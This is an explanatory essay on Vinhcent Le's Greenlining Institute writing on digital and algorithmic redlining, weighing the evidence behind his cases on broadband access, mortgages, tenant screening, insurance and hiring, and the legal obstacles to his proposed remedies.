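# Vinhcent Le's Greenlining Institute writing on algorithmic bias and digital redlining

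## Who is Vinhcent Le, and what does "digital redlining" mean in his work?

Vinhcent Le is a California lawyer who led technology policy at the Greenlining Institute, a racial equity organisation in Oakland. Much of his writing there concerns how new technology affects neighbourhoods that banks once refused to serve because of who lived in them. The usual name for the harm is digital redlining, which covers both poorer internet service and unequal treatment by automated decision systems. These systems are software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about people, such as whether to grant a loan or accept a tenant.

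Le's main work on automated decisions is *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, which he wrote with Gissela Moya, a fellow at the Greenlining Institute, and which the institute published in February 2021. He also worked for years on internet access. The two subjects share a history but need separate evidence, since slow broadband in a neighbourhood is not evidence of how a lender's software treats the people who live there.

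### Le and the Greenlining Institute

Le studied political science at the University of California, San Diego, and law at UC Irvine. He then clerked for a public defender's office and two federal agencies, according to *Vinhcent Le*, his author page at Governing, a magazine about state and local government. He joined the Greenlining Institute as a fellow in 2016, according to *California Officials Announce Board Member Appointees to the California Privacy Protection Agency*, a note from the law firm Perkins Coie. He joined that agency's board in March 2021 and has since left. After his fellowship, his titles at Greenlining included interim director of economic equity. IAPP's *Vinhcent Le*, an undated profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists him as vice president of AI policy at TechEquity, another advocacy organisation.

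The Greenlining Institute was founded in 1993, and its name reverses the word "redlining". Le told MediaJustice, an advocacy group, that greenlining means bringing investment and opportunity to communities of colour. On a podcast of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he said the institute's founders set out to oppose redlining and close the racial wealth gap. *Discrimination in Technology* (2022), by Debra Gore-Mann, then the institute's president, and Le, puts that gap at eight cents of wealth for the median Black family and ten cents for a Latino family for every dollar a white family holds.

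### Redlining, and what the law counts as discrimination

Redlining means denying loans, investment or services to neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. The name comes from maps that federal housing officials drew up during the Great Depression. *Digital redlining* (Skinner, Levy and Burtch, 2023) describes their history. In 1933 Congress provided for the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which refinanced the mortgages of people facing foreclosure. Its appraisers worked with researchers at the Federal Home Loan Bank Board to colour-code city neighbourhoods by lending risk: green for A ("best"), blue for B ("still desirable"), yellow for C ("definitely declining") and red for D ("hazardous"). They considered house prices, repair costs, rents and who lived there, grading neighbourhoods higher for American-born white residents who were not Jewish and lower for immigrants and people of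 colour.

Such beliefs were common in the property trade before any federal agency adopted them, so the maps recorded segregation as well as reinforcing it. The maps still had a large effect. Skinner and colleagues quote an estimate by the economists Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder that the maps account for 15 to 30% of the gap in home ownership between 1950 and 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values. Le and Moya, citing an earlier draft of the same study, give the home ownership figure as 30%.

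Explicit redlining has been illegal for decades. Whether its modern forms are illegal depends on a distinction in American discrimination law that Le and Moya set out early in the 2021 report. Disparate treatment means discriminating intentionally or basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group disproportionately and without adequate justification.

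Le and Moya use hiring software as their example. If it rejects women because they are women, that is disparate treatment. If it instead rejects everyone under six feet tall, there is no disparate treatment on its face, because height is not a protected characteristic and the same rule applies to both sexes. But the rule would turn away most men and nearly every woman, which may amount to disparate impact, depending on the employer's justification. Le and Moya don't mention that an employer who chose the height rule to keep women out would also be guilty of disparate treatment, since their definition includes intent.

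The appraisers of the 1930s explicitly used race to grade neighborhoods, which is a clear case of disparate treatment. Software that never receives anyone's race usually raises a question of disparate impact instead, which is harder to prove. Le told EFF that a plaintiff needs statistics on how the software treats different groups, and that the company holds the data.

### Digital redlining as poorer internet service

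The Greenlining Institute's technology page uses "digital redlining" to mean barriers to getting online and treats algorithmic bias as a separate problem. The fullest statement of that view is the Institute's *On the Wrong Side of the Digital Divide* (2020). The publication page credits only Moya, but the press release, *New Report Looks at Life on the Wrong Side*, names Le as co-author.

The paper centers on interviews with six people in Fresno and Oakland, which Greenlining conducted before the pandemic. One was Pitch, a 16-year-old in Fresno who lived with her parents and four siblings on $1,700 a month and did her web design assignments on a phone. Another was Miss A, a disabled Black woman in her sixties in Oakland, who relied on public libraries to get online for a class in nonprofit management. When the libraries closed, she dropped the class. Some interviewees said they could pay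 at most $15 a month for home internet. The interviews show what going without a connection is like, but six are too few to show how many people lack one.

The authors took their numbers from other people's surveys, with mixed results. They write that Latino households are about a third as likely as white ones to have home internet, and elsewhere on the same page that they are 21% less likely, which cannot both be right. They also write that California's wealthiest households are 16 times as likely to have home internet as the poorest. Even if every wealthy household had it, only about 6% of the poorest would be online, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the ratio compares households without a connection.

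Greenlining bases its claim of digital redlining on a map of internet access around Oakland, which it found closely resembled the official redlining maps of the 1930s. It concludes that areas which banks once redlined "are digitally redlined today", and blames internet companies for building fast networks in wealthy neighbourhoods while ignoring low-income communities of colour.

A similarity between two maps shows that disadvantage has stayed in the same places, but not why. Providers may have passed those neighbourhoods over, or the cables may be there but families whom redlining left poorer cannot afford the bill. Either would produce the same red patches, because Greenlining's colours combine connection speed, the share of households that subscribe, and cost relative to income. Greenlining's proposed remedies cover both possibilities. It asks California to build fibre across the state,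 encourage more competition, and require every provider to offer low-income households a $10-a-month plan.

Skinner and colleagues, at the University of Florida, ran a much larger test that distinguishes between the two explanations by measuring broadband supply and use separately. They laid digital copies of the old maps, covering 8,868 neighbourhoods in 196 metropolitan areas, over modern census boundaries. If half of a census tract lay inside an old neighbourhood, they assigned half of its people to that neighbourhood. They measured supply using internet providers' six-monthly reports to the Federal Communications Commission on the service they offered, from December 2014 to June 2019. They measured use from households' answers about home broadband in Census Bureau surveys from 2015 to 2019.

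Their model of home use has this form:

*n* ~ Binomial(*N*, *θ*), with logit(*θ*) = *β*₀ + *β*(grade) + *α*(city) + *α*(state) + *α*(region)

Here *N* is the number of people in the comparison, *n* is the number of them with broadband at home, and *θ* is the probability that any one of them has it. The *α* terms account for differences between cities, states and regions, so that *β*(grade) measures how access varies with the grade an appraiser gave the neighbourhood about eighty years earlier.

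They found almost no difference in supply between grades for any common type of connection, but use fell steadily from A to D: 93.2% of people in A neighbourhoods had broadband at home, 91.0% in B, 88.7% in C and 87.5% in D. That gap of 5.7 percentage points is probably an underestimate, because these overall figures count only people who already have a computer at home. Use also fell with grade within income bands. Among households earning under $20,000 a year, about two thirds had access in A neighbourhoods and just over half in D neighbourhoods, while above $75,000 the difference was under four points. Access also differed by race, with Black residents of A neighbourhoods less likely to have broadband (90%) than white residents of D neighbourhoods (93%).

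The pattern Greenlining saw in Oakland appears across many cities in what households have, but not in what providers report offering. That fits cost as an explanation better than neglect by providers. But the study can't rule out neglect, because it leaves out price and actual speed, and federal reporting rules allowed a company to count a whole area as served if it reached a single household there. Skinner and colleagues cite a 2017 National Digital Inclusion Alliance investigation in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which found that one provider was much more likely to offer its newest and fastest service in better-off suburbs than in the poorest parts of Cleveland.

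The design also cannot prove that the old maps caused the gap. The researchers found a correlation between the two that survives some obvious checks. Their model has no term for present-day income or race. They reran it for each income band and each racial group, but the census data did not let them look at both at once.

Le's later fieldwork in Oakland also suggests that cost is a barrier to getting online, along with a lack of equipment and information. Greenlining ran the Town Link programme there with the city, providing refurbished laptops, computer classes and help signing up for cheap internet plans. *Achieving Digital Equity* (Le and Phan, 2023) reports a survey of 766 residents. Among households with incomes of $20,000 or less, 58% had internet at home. Over a quarter of all respondents had no computer at home, and about two thirds had never heard of the federal subsidy for internet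 bills. Town Link's partners sought out the people most likely to be offline, and Le and Phan state that the results do not represent Oakland as a whole.

### Algorithmic redlining

Le uses a narrower term, algorithmic redlining, for automated decisions that reproduce the pattern of redlining without using race as an input. This usually happens through a proxy variable, a permitted input such as a ZIP code that carries information about a protected characteristic. Le and Moya imagine a bank that has long charged unfairly high interest in a mostly Black ZIP code. Software trained on the bank's records can keep charging more there without any data on applicants' race.

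The idea is older than Le's use of it. Safiya Noble wrote of "technological redlining" in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), a book about search engines, and Sara Safransky published an article on algorithms and "redlining the smart city" in 2020. Le and Moya do not cite Noble but draw heavily on Safransky. They took from her their account of planning software in Detroit and the broader argument that house prices and arrest records reflect past discrimination, so software that treats them as neutral will perpetuate it. Their legal framework comes mostly from two law journal articles, by Barocas and Selbst (2016) on how accurate data can still stand in for race, and by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) on proving discrimination when an algorithm makes the decision.

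Le mainly connected the idea of digital redlining to Greenlining's founding cause and brought it to a wider audience. The Greenlining Institute put "algorithmic redlining" at the top of its press release for the 2021 report. Le then used the phrase in the headline of an opinion piece in Governing, *Algorithmic Redlining Is Real. Why Not Algorithmic Greenlining?*, where he again compared maps of poor neighbourhoods today with those of the 1930s. In their 2022 slides, he and Gore-Mann traced the two senses of digital redlining to the same origin. They wrote that the legacy of redlining survives both in the data that guides who gets new technology and in the data that algorithms learn from.

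### The writings and who wrote them

Le told MediaJustice that he wrote *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, a primer, because people outside the technology industry kept asking him what algorithms were, how anything driven by data could be unfair, and what the law already covered. He and Moya drew their cases from academic papers, journalism, a lawsuit and a state audit. They collected no new data on any algorithm, so each case is only as strong as the research behind it. Greenlining did do some fieldwork of its own for the internet access reports.

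| Date | Work | Author | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *On the Wrong Side of the Digital Divide* | Moya and Le | Greenlining Institute | Internet access |
| February 2021 | *Algorithmic Bias Explained* | Le and Moya | Greenlining Institute | Automated decisions |
| 2021 | Opinion piece on algorithmic redlining | Le | Governing | Automated decisions |
| By 2022 | Fact sheet on the bill AB 13 | Greenlining, no individual credited in EFF's list | Greenlining | Automated decisions |
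| 2022 | *How to Fix the Internet*, episode 107 | Interview with Le | EFF | Automated decisions and privacy |
| April 2023 | *Achieving Digital Equity* | Le and Phan | Greenlining | Internet access |

References to AB 13, a California bill on automated decision systems, help date two of these items. Le wrote the *Governing* piece while the bill was pending, and on the podcast he described it as the previous year's effort. Greenlining's campaign also included *Algorithmic racial and gender bias is real*, an opinion piece in *The Sacramento Bee* that makes much the same case about ZIP codes and policing data, but Moya was its sole author.

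## How does the work say algorithms discriminate, and do its cases hold up?

In the Greenlining Institute's 2021 report, Le and Moya attribute most algorithmic bias to developers' choices rather than to any wish to discriminate. Developers choose what the software should predict, which inputs it may use and which records it learns from, and each choice can introduce bias. The reasoning is sound, but later research or court rulings have complicated some of the cases they use to illustrate it, and some other cases do not concern race.

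### How bias gets into the software

Software can only predict something measurable, so a developer has to pick a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. An employer who wants productive workers might pick hours worked, but Le and Moya point out that this would count against women with heavier childcare duties. They also give a real example, a hospital system that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The software's cost predictions were not biased, but Black patients typically use less health care than white patients, so they had to be sicker before the software selected them. The developer said the hospital system had misused the tool.

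Even accurate inputs can lead an algorithm to discriminate. Arrest records may correctly list the people police arrested and still be a poor guide to who broke the law. Le and Moya cite researchers who ran PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen, on Oakland police data. In that simulation, arrest records acted as a proxy variable for race, and the program targeted Black neighbourhoods at twice the rate of white ones, although drug use is about the same across races.

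The data a program learns from can also under-represent some people. CheXNet, which looks for lung disease in chest X-rays, did worse at diagnosing women when only a quarter of its training images came from women. The difference disappeared when researchers trained it on equal numbers of men and women.

Software can also repeat old decisions recorded in its training data, as in the report's example of a bank that overcharged borrowers in a mostly Black ZIP code. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank charged equally risky borrowers 5% interest in most places and 5.5% in that ZIP code. Software built to reproduce those rates would add half a percentage point for anyone who lives there. White borrowers there would pay it too, and Black borrowers elsewhere would not, but most of the people paying it would be Black.

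This follows directly only if the software predicts the bank's own past rates. If the bank trained it to predict defaults, it would not copy the surcharge, though it might still penalise the ZIP code if higher payments had pushed more residents into default. Le and Moya say a court would need to see what a program is designed to predict, as well as the program and its training data.

### Mortgages

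For credit, Le and Moya rely on a 2019 UC Berkeley working paper, which estimated that lenders overcharged Black and Latino mortgage borrowers by $765 million a year compared with equally qualified white borrowers. An earlier draft, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2018), *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech*, estimated $250 million to $500 million a year. The published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimates over $450 million. This final figure came out after Le and Moya's February 2021 report, but anyone who quotes the report today should use it.

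The Berkeley researchers start from American lending law, which lets a lender charge more for a riskier loan but not put minority borrowers at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to creditworthiness. They therefore studied loans on which someone else carries most of the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee some of these loans, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. If borrowers of equal risk pay different rates on such loans, default risk can hardly explain the difference.

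Le and Moya acknowledge that online lenders, which rely on algorithms, overcharged Black and Latino borrowers less than traditional lenders did. The published paper by Bartlett and colleagues supports this only in part. They found similar pricing gaps at both kinds of lender on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Online lenders had smaller gaps only on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Le and Moya may therefore have overstated how much better online lenders did, but if traditional lenders produce much the same gap, it is weak evidence of a harm specific to algorithms.

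Two Federal Reserve economists dispute that the gap shows discrimination, and Le and Moya mention them only in an endnote. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, argue that the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. A borrower can pay "discount points" upfront, each worth 1% of the loan, to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate and receive cash towards closing costs. The Berkeley researchers could not see which borrowers had done this, but Bhutta and Hizmo could for FHA home-purchase loans made in 2014 and 2015. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 2 to 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than white borrowers with similar credit scores who used the same lender. They also paid less upfront, which offset the difference, and lenders offered every group the same trade-off between points and rate.

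That is a serious objection, but it has limits. Bhutta and Hizmo could not rule out that lenders steer minority borrowers towards higher-rate loans, though they think it unlikely. They also found that lenders earned about $130 more on a Black borrower's loan, because loans with higher rates and lower upfront costs are more profitable. Because they compared customers of the same lender, their main results would miss any harm from minority borrowers ending up with more expensive lenders. This last limit matters for Le's explanation, given on EFF's podcast, that borrowers of colour paid more because their neighbourhoods had less competition between lenders. He presented this as an established finding, whereas the 2021 report says only that the Berkeley researchers suggest it.

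A later study from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to points. Popick (2022), in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, used 2020 lending records that include points and credits. According to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about six basis points more on conventional purchase loans. They also paid more in points, and their total loan costs were higher even though they received more lender credits. The extra cost on these loans was $1,583 for Black borrowers and $1,725 for Hispanic borrowers, compared with $541 and $26 on FHA loans, the kind Bhutta and Hizmo studied.

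Any of these rate gaps is modest for a single household. Each basis point adds about $30 to the first year's interest on a $300,000 loan.

| Source of the rate gap | Loans | Gap in basis points | Extra interest a year on $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutta and Hizmo, raw averages | FHA purchase, 2014–15 | 8 (Black), 10 (Hispanic) | $240, $300 |
| Bhutta and Hizmo, similar borrowers at the same lender | FHA purchase, 2014–15 | 2–3 | $60–90 |
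| Popick | Conventional purchase, 2020 | About 6 | About $180 |

Being refused a loan can matter far more than paying a few extra basis points. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined confidential data on applications, including results from automated underwriting systems that do not receive the applicant's race. These systems approved minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and borrow more heavily, less often. Measured risk factors explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals, leaving one to two percentage points, at least part of which was explained by risk factors missing from the data.

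Bhutta and colleagues treat this as evidence that lenders' racial bias plays a limited role. Le would probably ask why the credit scores differ. If they differ partly because of past discrimination, race-blind software can predict default accurately and still perpetuate the effects of redlining. The two positions are compatible because they address different questions. The main legal issue is whether the lender has an adequate justification.

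Newer software might also discriminate more directly. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang varied the applicant's race and credit score on real loan applications. The language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, although the researchers found that the disparities can be eliminated. The experiment varied race itself, so it is not evidence about proxies, and it tested language models rather than a lender's working system.

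### Tenant screening

Le and Moya's main housing case is CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's program for searching applicants' criminal records. They say it kept a mother from living with her disabled 14-year-old son because of a shoplifting arrest. The age is almost certainly wrong, since his mother, Carmen Arroyo, was his conservator and Connecticut appoints conservators for adults. The rest is broadly right. In April 2016 the landlord's management company, WinnResidential, rejected Mikhail Arroyo after CrimSAFE found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. He could not move in until June 2017, after the charge had been withdrawn.

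The lawsuit that Le and Moya cite has since gone against the Arroyos. On 20 February 2026, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) that CoreLogic had not caused the denial of housing. The landlord chooses which kinds of offence CrimSAFE should look for, how serious they must be and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges, and can accept an applicant despite a match. Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling* (2026) explains that the court held these independent decisions broke the chain of causation between CoreLogic's conduct and the harm. In June 2026, the ruling was still the latest entry in Law360's running list of coverage, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*.

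The court dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim on behalf of Black applicants because the centre had suffered no injury of its own, and Arroyo's claim, which concerned Hispanic applicants, failed on causation. The court did not find that CrimSAFE treats racial groups equally. According to Humber's *A Home for Digital Equity* (2023), a law review article on algorithmic redlining in rental housing, the trial court had not analysed disparate impact either. The judges also rejected the trial court's view that the Fair Housing Act excludes companies like CoreLogic, so another screening company could still be liable on different facts.

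CrimSAFE is also a poor example of software that learns to discriminate, because it filters records by rules that a landlord sets. Any racial disparity comes from the records and the rules. Humber contrasts it with SafeRent's tenant scores, which are calculated from data such as credit reports and eviction history. In a separate lawsuit, two Black women in Massachusetts said they had been denied apartments because of low scores, despite years of good rental history. Such scores leave less of the judgement to the landlord, so the appeals court's reasoning may apply less well to them.

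The Arroyo case supports Le's complaint that people cannot find out who made a decision about them. On-site staff saw only "Record(s) Found". The landlord, WinnResidential, told a state commission that it did not know the details behind each denial and trusted CoreLogic's reports, but its rejection letter said the decision was not CoreLogic's. The Second Circuit held the landlord responsible for the decision.

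### Detroit's Market Value Analysis

Le's example closest to the original meaning of redlining is the Market Value Analysis (MVA), a tool that uses figures such as house prices, vacancies, foreclosures and home ownership to sort a city's neighbourhoods by the strength of their housing markets. Le wrote in Governing that Detroit officials used it to justify cutting off water and sewage services and withholding redevelopment money in "weak markets", the city's poorest and Blackest neighbourhoods. He also wrote that the MVA's recommendations in Indianapolis put home repair, small-business support and foreclosure prevention out of reach of the most distressed areas.

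Both claims are secondhand. Le and Moya cite only Safransky's article for the Detroit account. For Indianapolis, they read the city's investment strategy themselves, but they were less sure than the main text of their report suggests. They write in an endnote that the plan "appears to follow" the MVA's recommendations, which favour job training and social services in distressed areas over investment in buildings and streets. Le left that caution out of the opinion piece.

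Governing printed a reply from Ira Goldstein of the Reinvestment Fund, which makes the tool. He said the MVA is not a black box, because its makers disclose every variable and how they combine them, and local stakeholders discuss each analysis. He noted that Philadelphia first used it in 2001 as part of a $300 million programme that cleaned up vacant lots and offered home-improvement loans to people with poor credit. He wrote that Detroit's version helped send resources to the city's most challenged neighbourhoods, and that Indianapolis used the tool to match every neighbourhood with suitable programmes.

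Goldstein is convincing on transparency. Le complained in the same piece that the public can rarely see how such software works, but that complaint fits the MVA poorly. The Philadelphia programme also shows that a city can use the map to direct help towards weak markets. Goldstein also fairly points out that a map can expose unequal lending without causing it. In St Louis, for instance, only 8% of home sales in distressed markets had a recorded mortgage, compared with over 95% in the strongest.

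Goldstein does not answer the most serious charge. His reply never mentions the water and sewage cuts or denies that the Reinvestment Fund encourages cities to invest in stronger markets first. He argues that because Detroit was 83% Black, nobody was preferring a white neighbourhood to a Black one. But a mostly Black city can still take money from its poorest and most heavily Black areas. Having a programme for every neighbourhood in Indianapolis is compatible with Le's claim that the most distressed ones were offered less. Goldstein also does not address Le's point that inputs such as house prices and foreclosures partly record past discrimination.

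How much the MVA changed officials' decisions remains in dispute. Le says that officials used it to "justify" their decisions, which suggests they might have made the same ones without it. Showing that the MVA itself redirected money would require comparing spending before and after a city adopted it, or between similar cities with and without it. Neither Le nor Goldstein offers such a comparison.

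### Car insurance

On insurance, Le and Moya cite a 2017 ProPublica analysis that compared premiums with insurers' payouts in California, Illinois, Texas and Missouri. This is a sensible test, since higher payouts in an area would give insurers a reason to charge more there. ProPublica found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more than those in white neighbourhoods with nearly the same accident risk. Le and Moya add that premiums in mostly Black ZIP codes are 60% higher overall despite similar risk, but that figure comes from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, not ProPublica.

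This is evidence of a price gap between neighbourhoods, and it fits Le's account of ZIP codes as proxies, but it does not show how any insurer's software produced the gap. Le and Moya include no response from insurers or state regulators, so readers cannot tell whether the companies had another explanation, such as differences in theft or repair costs that accident figures would miss. Their other insurance example, Allstate's pricing formula in Maryland, is about charging "big spenders" more and is not directly about race.

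### Hiring

The report's one hiring case is about sex discrimination. In 2014 Amazon began developing a program to rate job applicants' résumés and trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men. According to the Reuters story that Le and Moya cite, the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" or the names of women's colleges, although it did not use sex as an input. Amazon's researchers could not fix the problem and dropped the project. The case clearly illustrates both unrepresentative training data and proxies, but it doesn't show racial bias.

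*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on race. It uses records of about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The models did not use race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one.

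The researchers applied the federal "four-fifths rule", which compares how often an employer selects each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant can prompt an investigation. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But employers hire for particular jobs, and the average can hide large differences between them. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed for them. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most favoured group, another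 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

These results support Le's central claim that software can produce racial disparities without receiving anyone's race. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. The cause could be unrepresentative employees in the training data, a proxy for race in the games or something else. The researchers also did not test whether game results predict performance at work, which an employer would need to show to justify the disparity. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers had to leave out jobs with too few such applicants, so they think their count of affected positions is too low.

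Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own plain-language summary, goes further and says that these tools increase racial bias. The paper cannot show that, because no human recruiters judged the same applicants without the software. People discriminate too, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with made-up résumés in which employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of positions. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show which method is fairer.

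## What remedies did Le propose, and what stands in their way?

The Greenlining Institute's 2021 report proposes three remedies: opening automated decision systems to inspection, giving algorithms data on race, and designing algorithms to direct money to disadvantaged communities, which Le and Moya call algorithmic greenlining. Discrimination law is the main obstacle to using race data, and has become a greater one since 2021. California's version of greenlining avoids this obstacle by leaving out race. The state has used it to direct billions of dollars, but it relies on a simple scoring formula rather than the predictive software that lenders and employers use.

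### Transparency and accountability

Le and Moya want the law to require impact assessments and audits. For an impact assessment, the operator of a system would consult the people affected, then set out in writing what the system does, whom it may harm and how to reduce the harm. In an audit, outsiders would examine the software and its data for bias. Both requirements would apply to systems used in employment, education, insurance, banking, housing, health care and public agencies. Regulators would get money to hire technical staff and the power to penalise companies.

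Le and Moya support these checks by arguing that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person. An employer who turns away every Black applicant can lie about the reason, or may not recognise it himself. Software works from data and instructions that a court can inspect, if someone has kept them.

They took this argument from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, a law article that they date to 2018. It explains what an investigator could do with the three things that Le and Moya want a court to see, which are the algorithm, its training data and its objective (the outcome it is built to predict):

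- With the algorithm, an investigator can resubmit a rejected application with one detail changed, or run thousands of applications through it and compare the results for different groups.
- With the training data, the investigator can see who is missing and train a second model. If the second model predicts much better, the company may have built its own carelessly or tampered with it.
- With the objective, the investigator can check the company's explanation against its past behaviour. An employer whose software predicts punctuality will struggle to defend that choice if punctuality never counted in its promotions.

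The same materials would show how much performance is lost by choosing a fairer model. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a hiring model that selects workers who are 1% more productive than those selected by a rival model, but reduces the number of minority hires by 10%. A court would know the size of both effects, but would still have to decide whether the extra productivity justifies the disparity.

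These remedies depend on records, but Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that firms often don't store the necessary data, especially for systems such as web search that learn continuously from huge volumes of it. Companies that sell software to governments also resist disclosure because the method is their product. Le and Moya list further barriers: people disagree about how much companies should disclose, no law required the checks at the time of writing, regulators lack expertise, and residents and other non-experts often have no part in the process.

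Le told EFF that advocates wanted the public to take part in developing algorithmic systems, but "none of us including me have figured out what does that look like". He thought people could at least say when a use of their data stops being helpful and becomes manipulative. He did not know how to involve them when engineers are working to a deadline and the technology is complicated. The 2021 report recommends building "systems for community input" but does not describe one.

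An auditor also needs to know the race of the people the software evaluated. Lenders collect this for mortgages, but for most other credit federal law forbids them to ask, with narrow exceptions. Le told EFF that lenders should be able to collect it for car loans, personal loans and small business loans. Transparency therefore depends partly on the report's more contentious proposal, to stop excluding race from the data.

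### Why leaving race out does not work

Many companies keep race out of their algorithms to avoid lawsuits. Le and Moya argue that software can still discriminate through proxy variables, and that removing every proxy makes its predictions worse. Specialists broadly agree with the first point. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim describes a consensus that hiding race or sex from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects. Hiding these traits also makes the effects harder to detect.

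Hiding a characteristic from a model can even create bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that uses past sales and managers' ratings to predict which of its sales staff will sell the most. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest score. Because the ratings are useful on the whole, a model that isn't given each person's sex applies them to everyone and underestimates the women. If the model is given that information, it can learn to ignore the ratings for women.

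Le and Moya's main evidence is a simulation of college admissions, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe in the same article. The researchers took their data from a federal survey that followed a national sample of pupils from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. They kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone on to a four-year college. They used high school records, including grades, test scores and activities, to predict who would have a college grade average below 2.75 on a four-point scale. They then simulated admitting half of the students.

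They compared three models. One had no information about race. Another adjusted the inputs so that Black and white students had the same average grades and test scores. The last used race directly, so it could interpret the same test score differently for each group. For every model, the researchers ranked Black and white students on separate lists and went down the Black list until they reached a chosen share of the class. They could then compare how many Black students each model admitted at the same academic standard:

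| Model | Share of admitted students with a grade average below 2.75 | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 14% | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted for race | 14% | 11% |
| Race-aware | 14% | 19% |

Le and Moya write that the race-aware model could admit twice as many Black students, though on these figures it is about 2.7 times as many. The reason given is that high school results predict college results differently for Black and white students, so a model that assumes one relationship for everybody badly misjudges some Black applicants. It rated as high risks some applicants whom the race-aware model rated among the safest.

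The size of the gain is questionable. If every student in the survey counted equally, the admitted half would be about 2,370 people, and 19% of them would be about 450, nearly every Black student in the sample. The race-aware model's advantage is in ranking Black applicants more accurately, but their ranking would hardly matter with so few left out. The experiment is stronger evidence that race-blind models can misjudge individuals than of how many more Black students a real college could admit.

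In more recent work, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) studied four years of real applications to a selective American institution. They removed race from an existing algorithm for deciding which applications staff should read first. The top-ranked group became less diverse, with no meaningful gain in academic merit. Removing applicants' intended majors had a smaller effect on diversity. They could observe how the rankings changed, but not whom the college would have admitted under each version.

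They also found that the rankings were unstable. When they retrained the same model on random resamples of the same data, at most 9% of applicants stayed in the top fifth every time. Much of an applicant's rank was therefore luck whether or not the model included race, but removing race made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

### What the law allows

Using a race-aware algorithm may be illegal even if it is more accurate. Le told EFF that if a company finds its algorithm treats people of colour worse and gives them a bonus to compensate, the bonus is itself disparate treatment. He blamed *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. Le said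 that no one had wanted to take up the issue since.

Le's account makes *Ricci* sound broader than it is. The court objected to New Haven discarding exam results because of race after people had studied for and taken the exam. It accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. A company that compares several models before using any of them on real applicants is probably safer than New Haven was. But Le was describing how company lawyers react, and a cautious lawyer might still advise against the comparison.

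Other limits apply to particular institutions. Since 1996, California's constitution, as amended by Proposition 209, has barred state and local government from giving preference by race in public employment, education and contracting. In June 2023, the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions nationwide in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Lee, Harvey and colleagues point out that colleges must now remove race from ranking algorithms that used it. American colleges can therefore no longer do what the 2021 report's admissions example describes.

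The federal government has also retreated from disparate impact, the legal theory on which Le mostly relies. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its own. These moves do not repeal the underlying statutes. Tenants and borrowers can still sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act covers it. But an audit that exposes a disparity is less useful if federal officials will not act on it. The 2015 ruling also has a drawback for Le, because it directed courts to prefer race-neutral remedies, as Le and Moya note.

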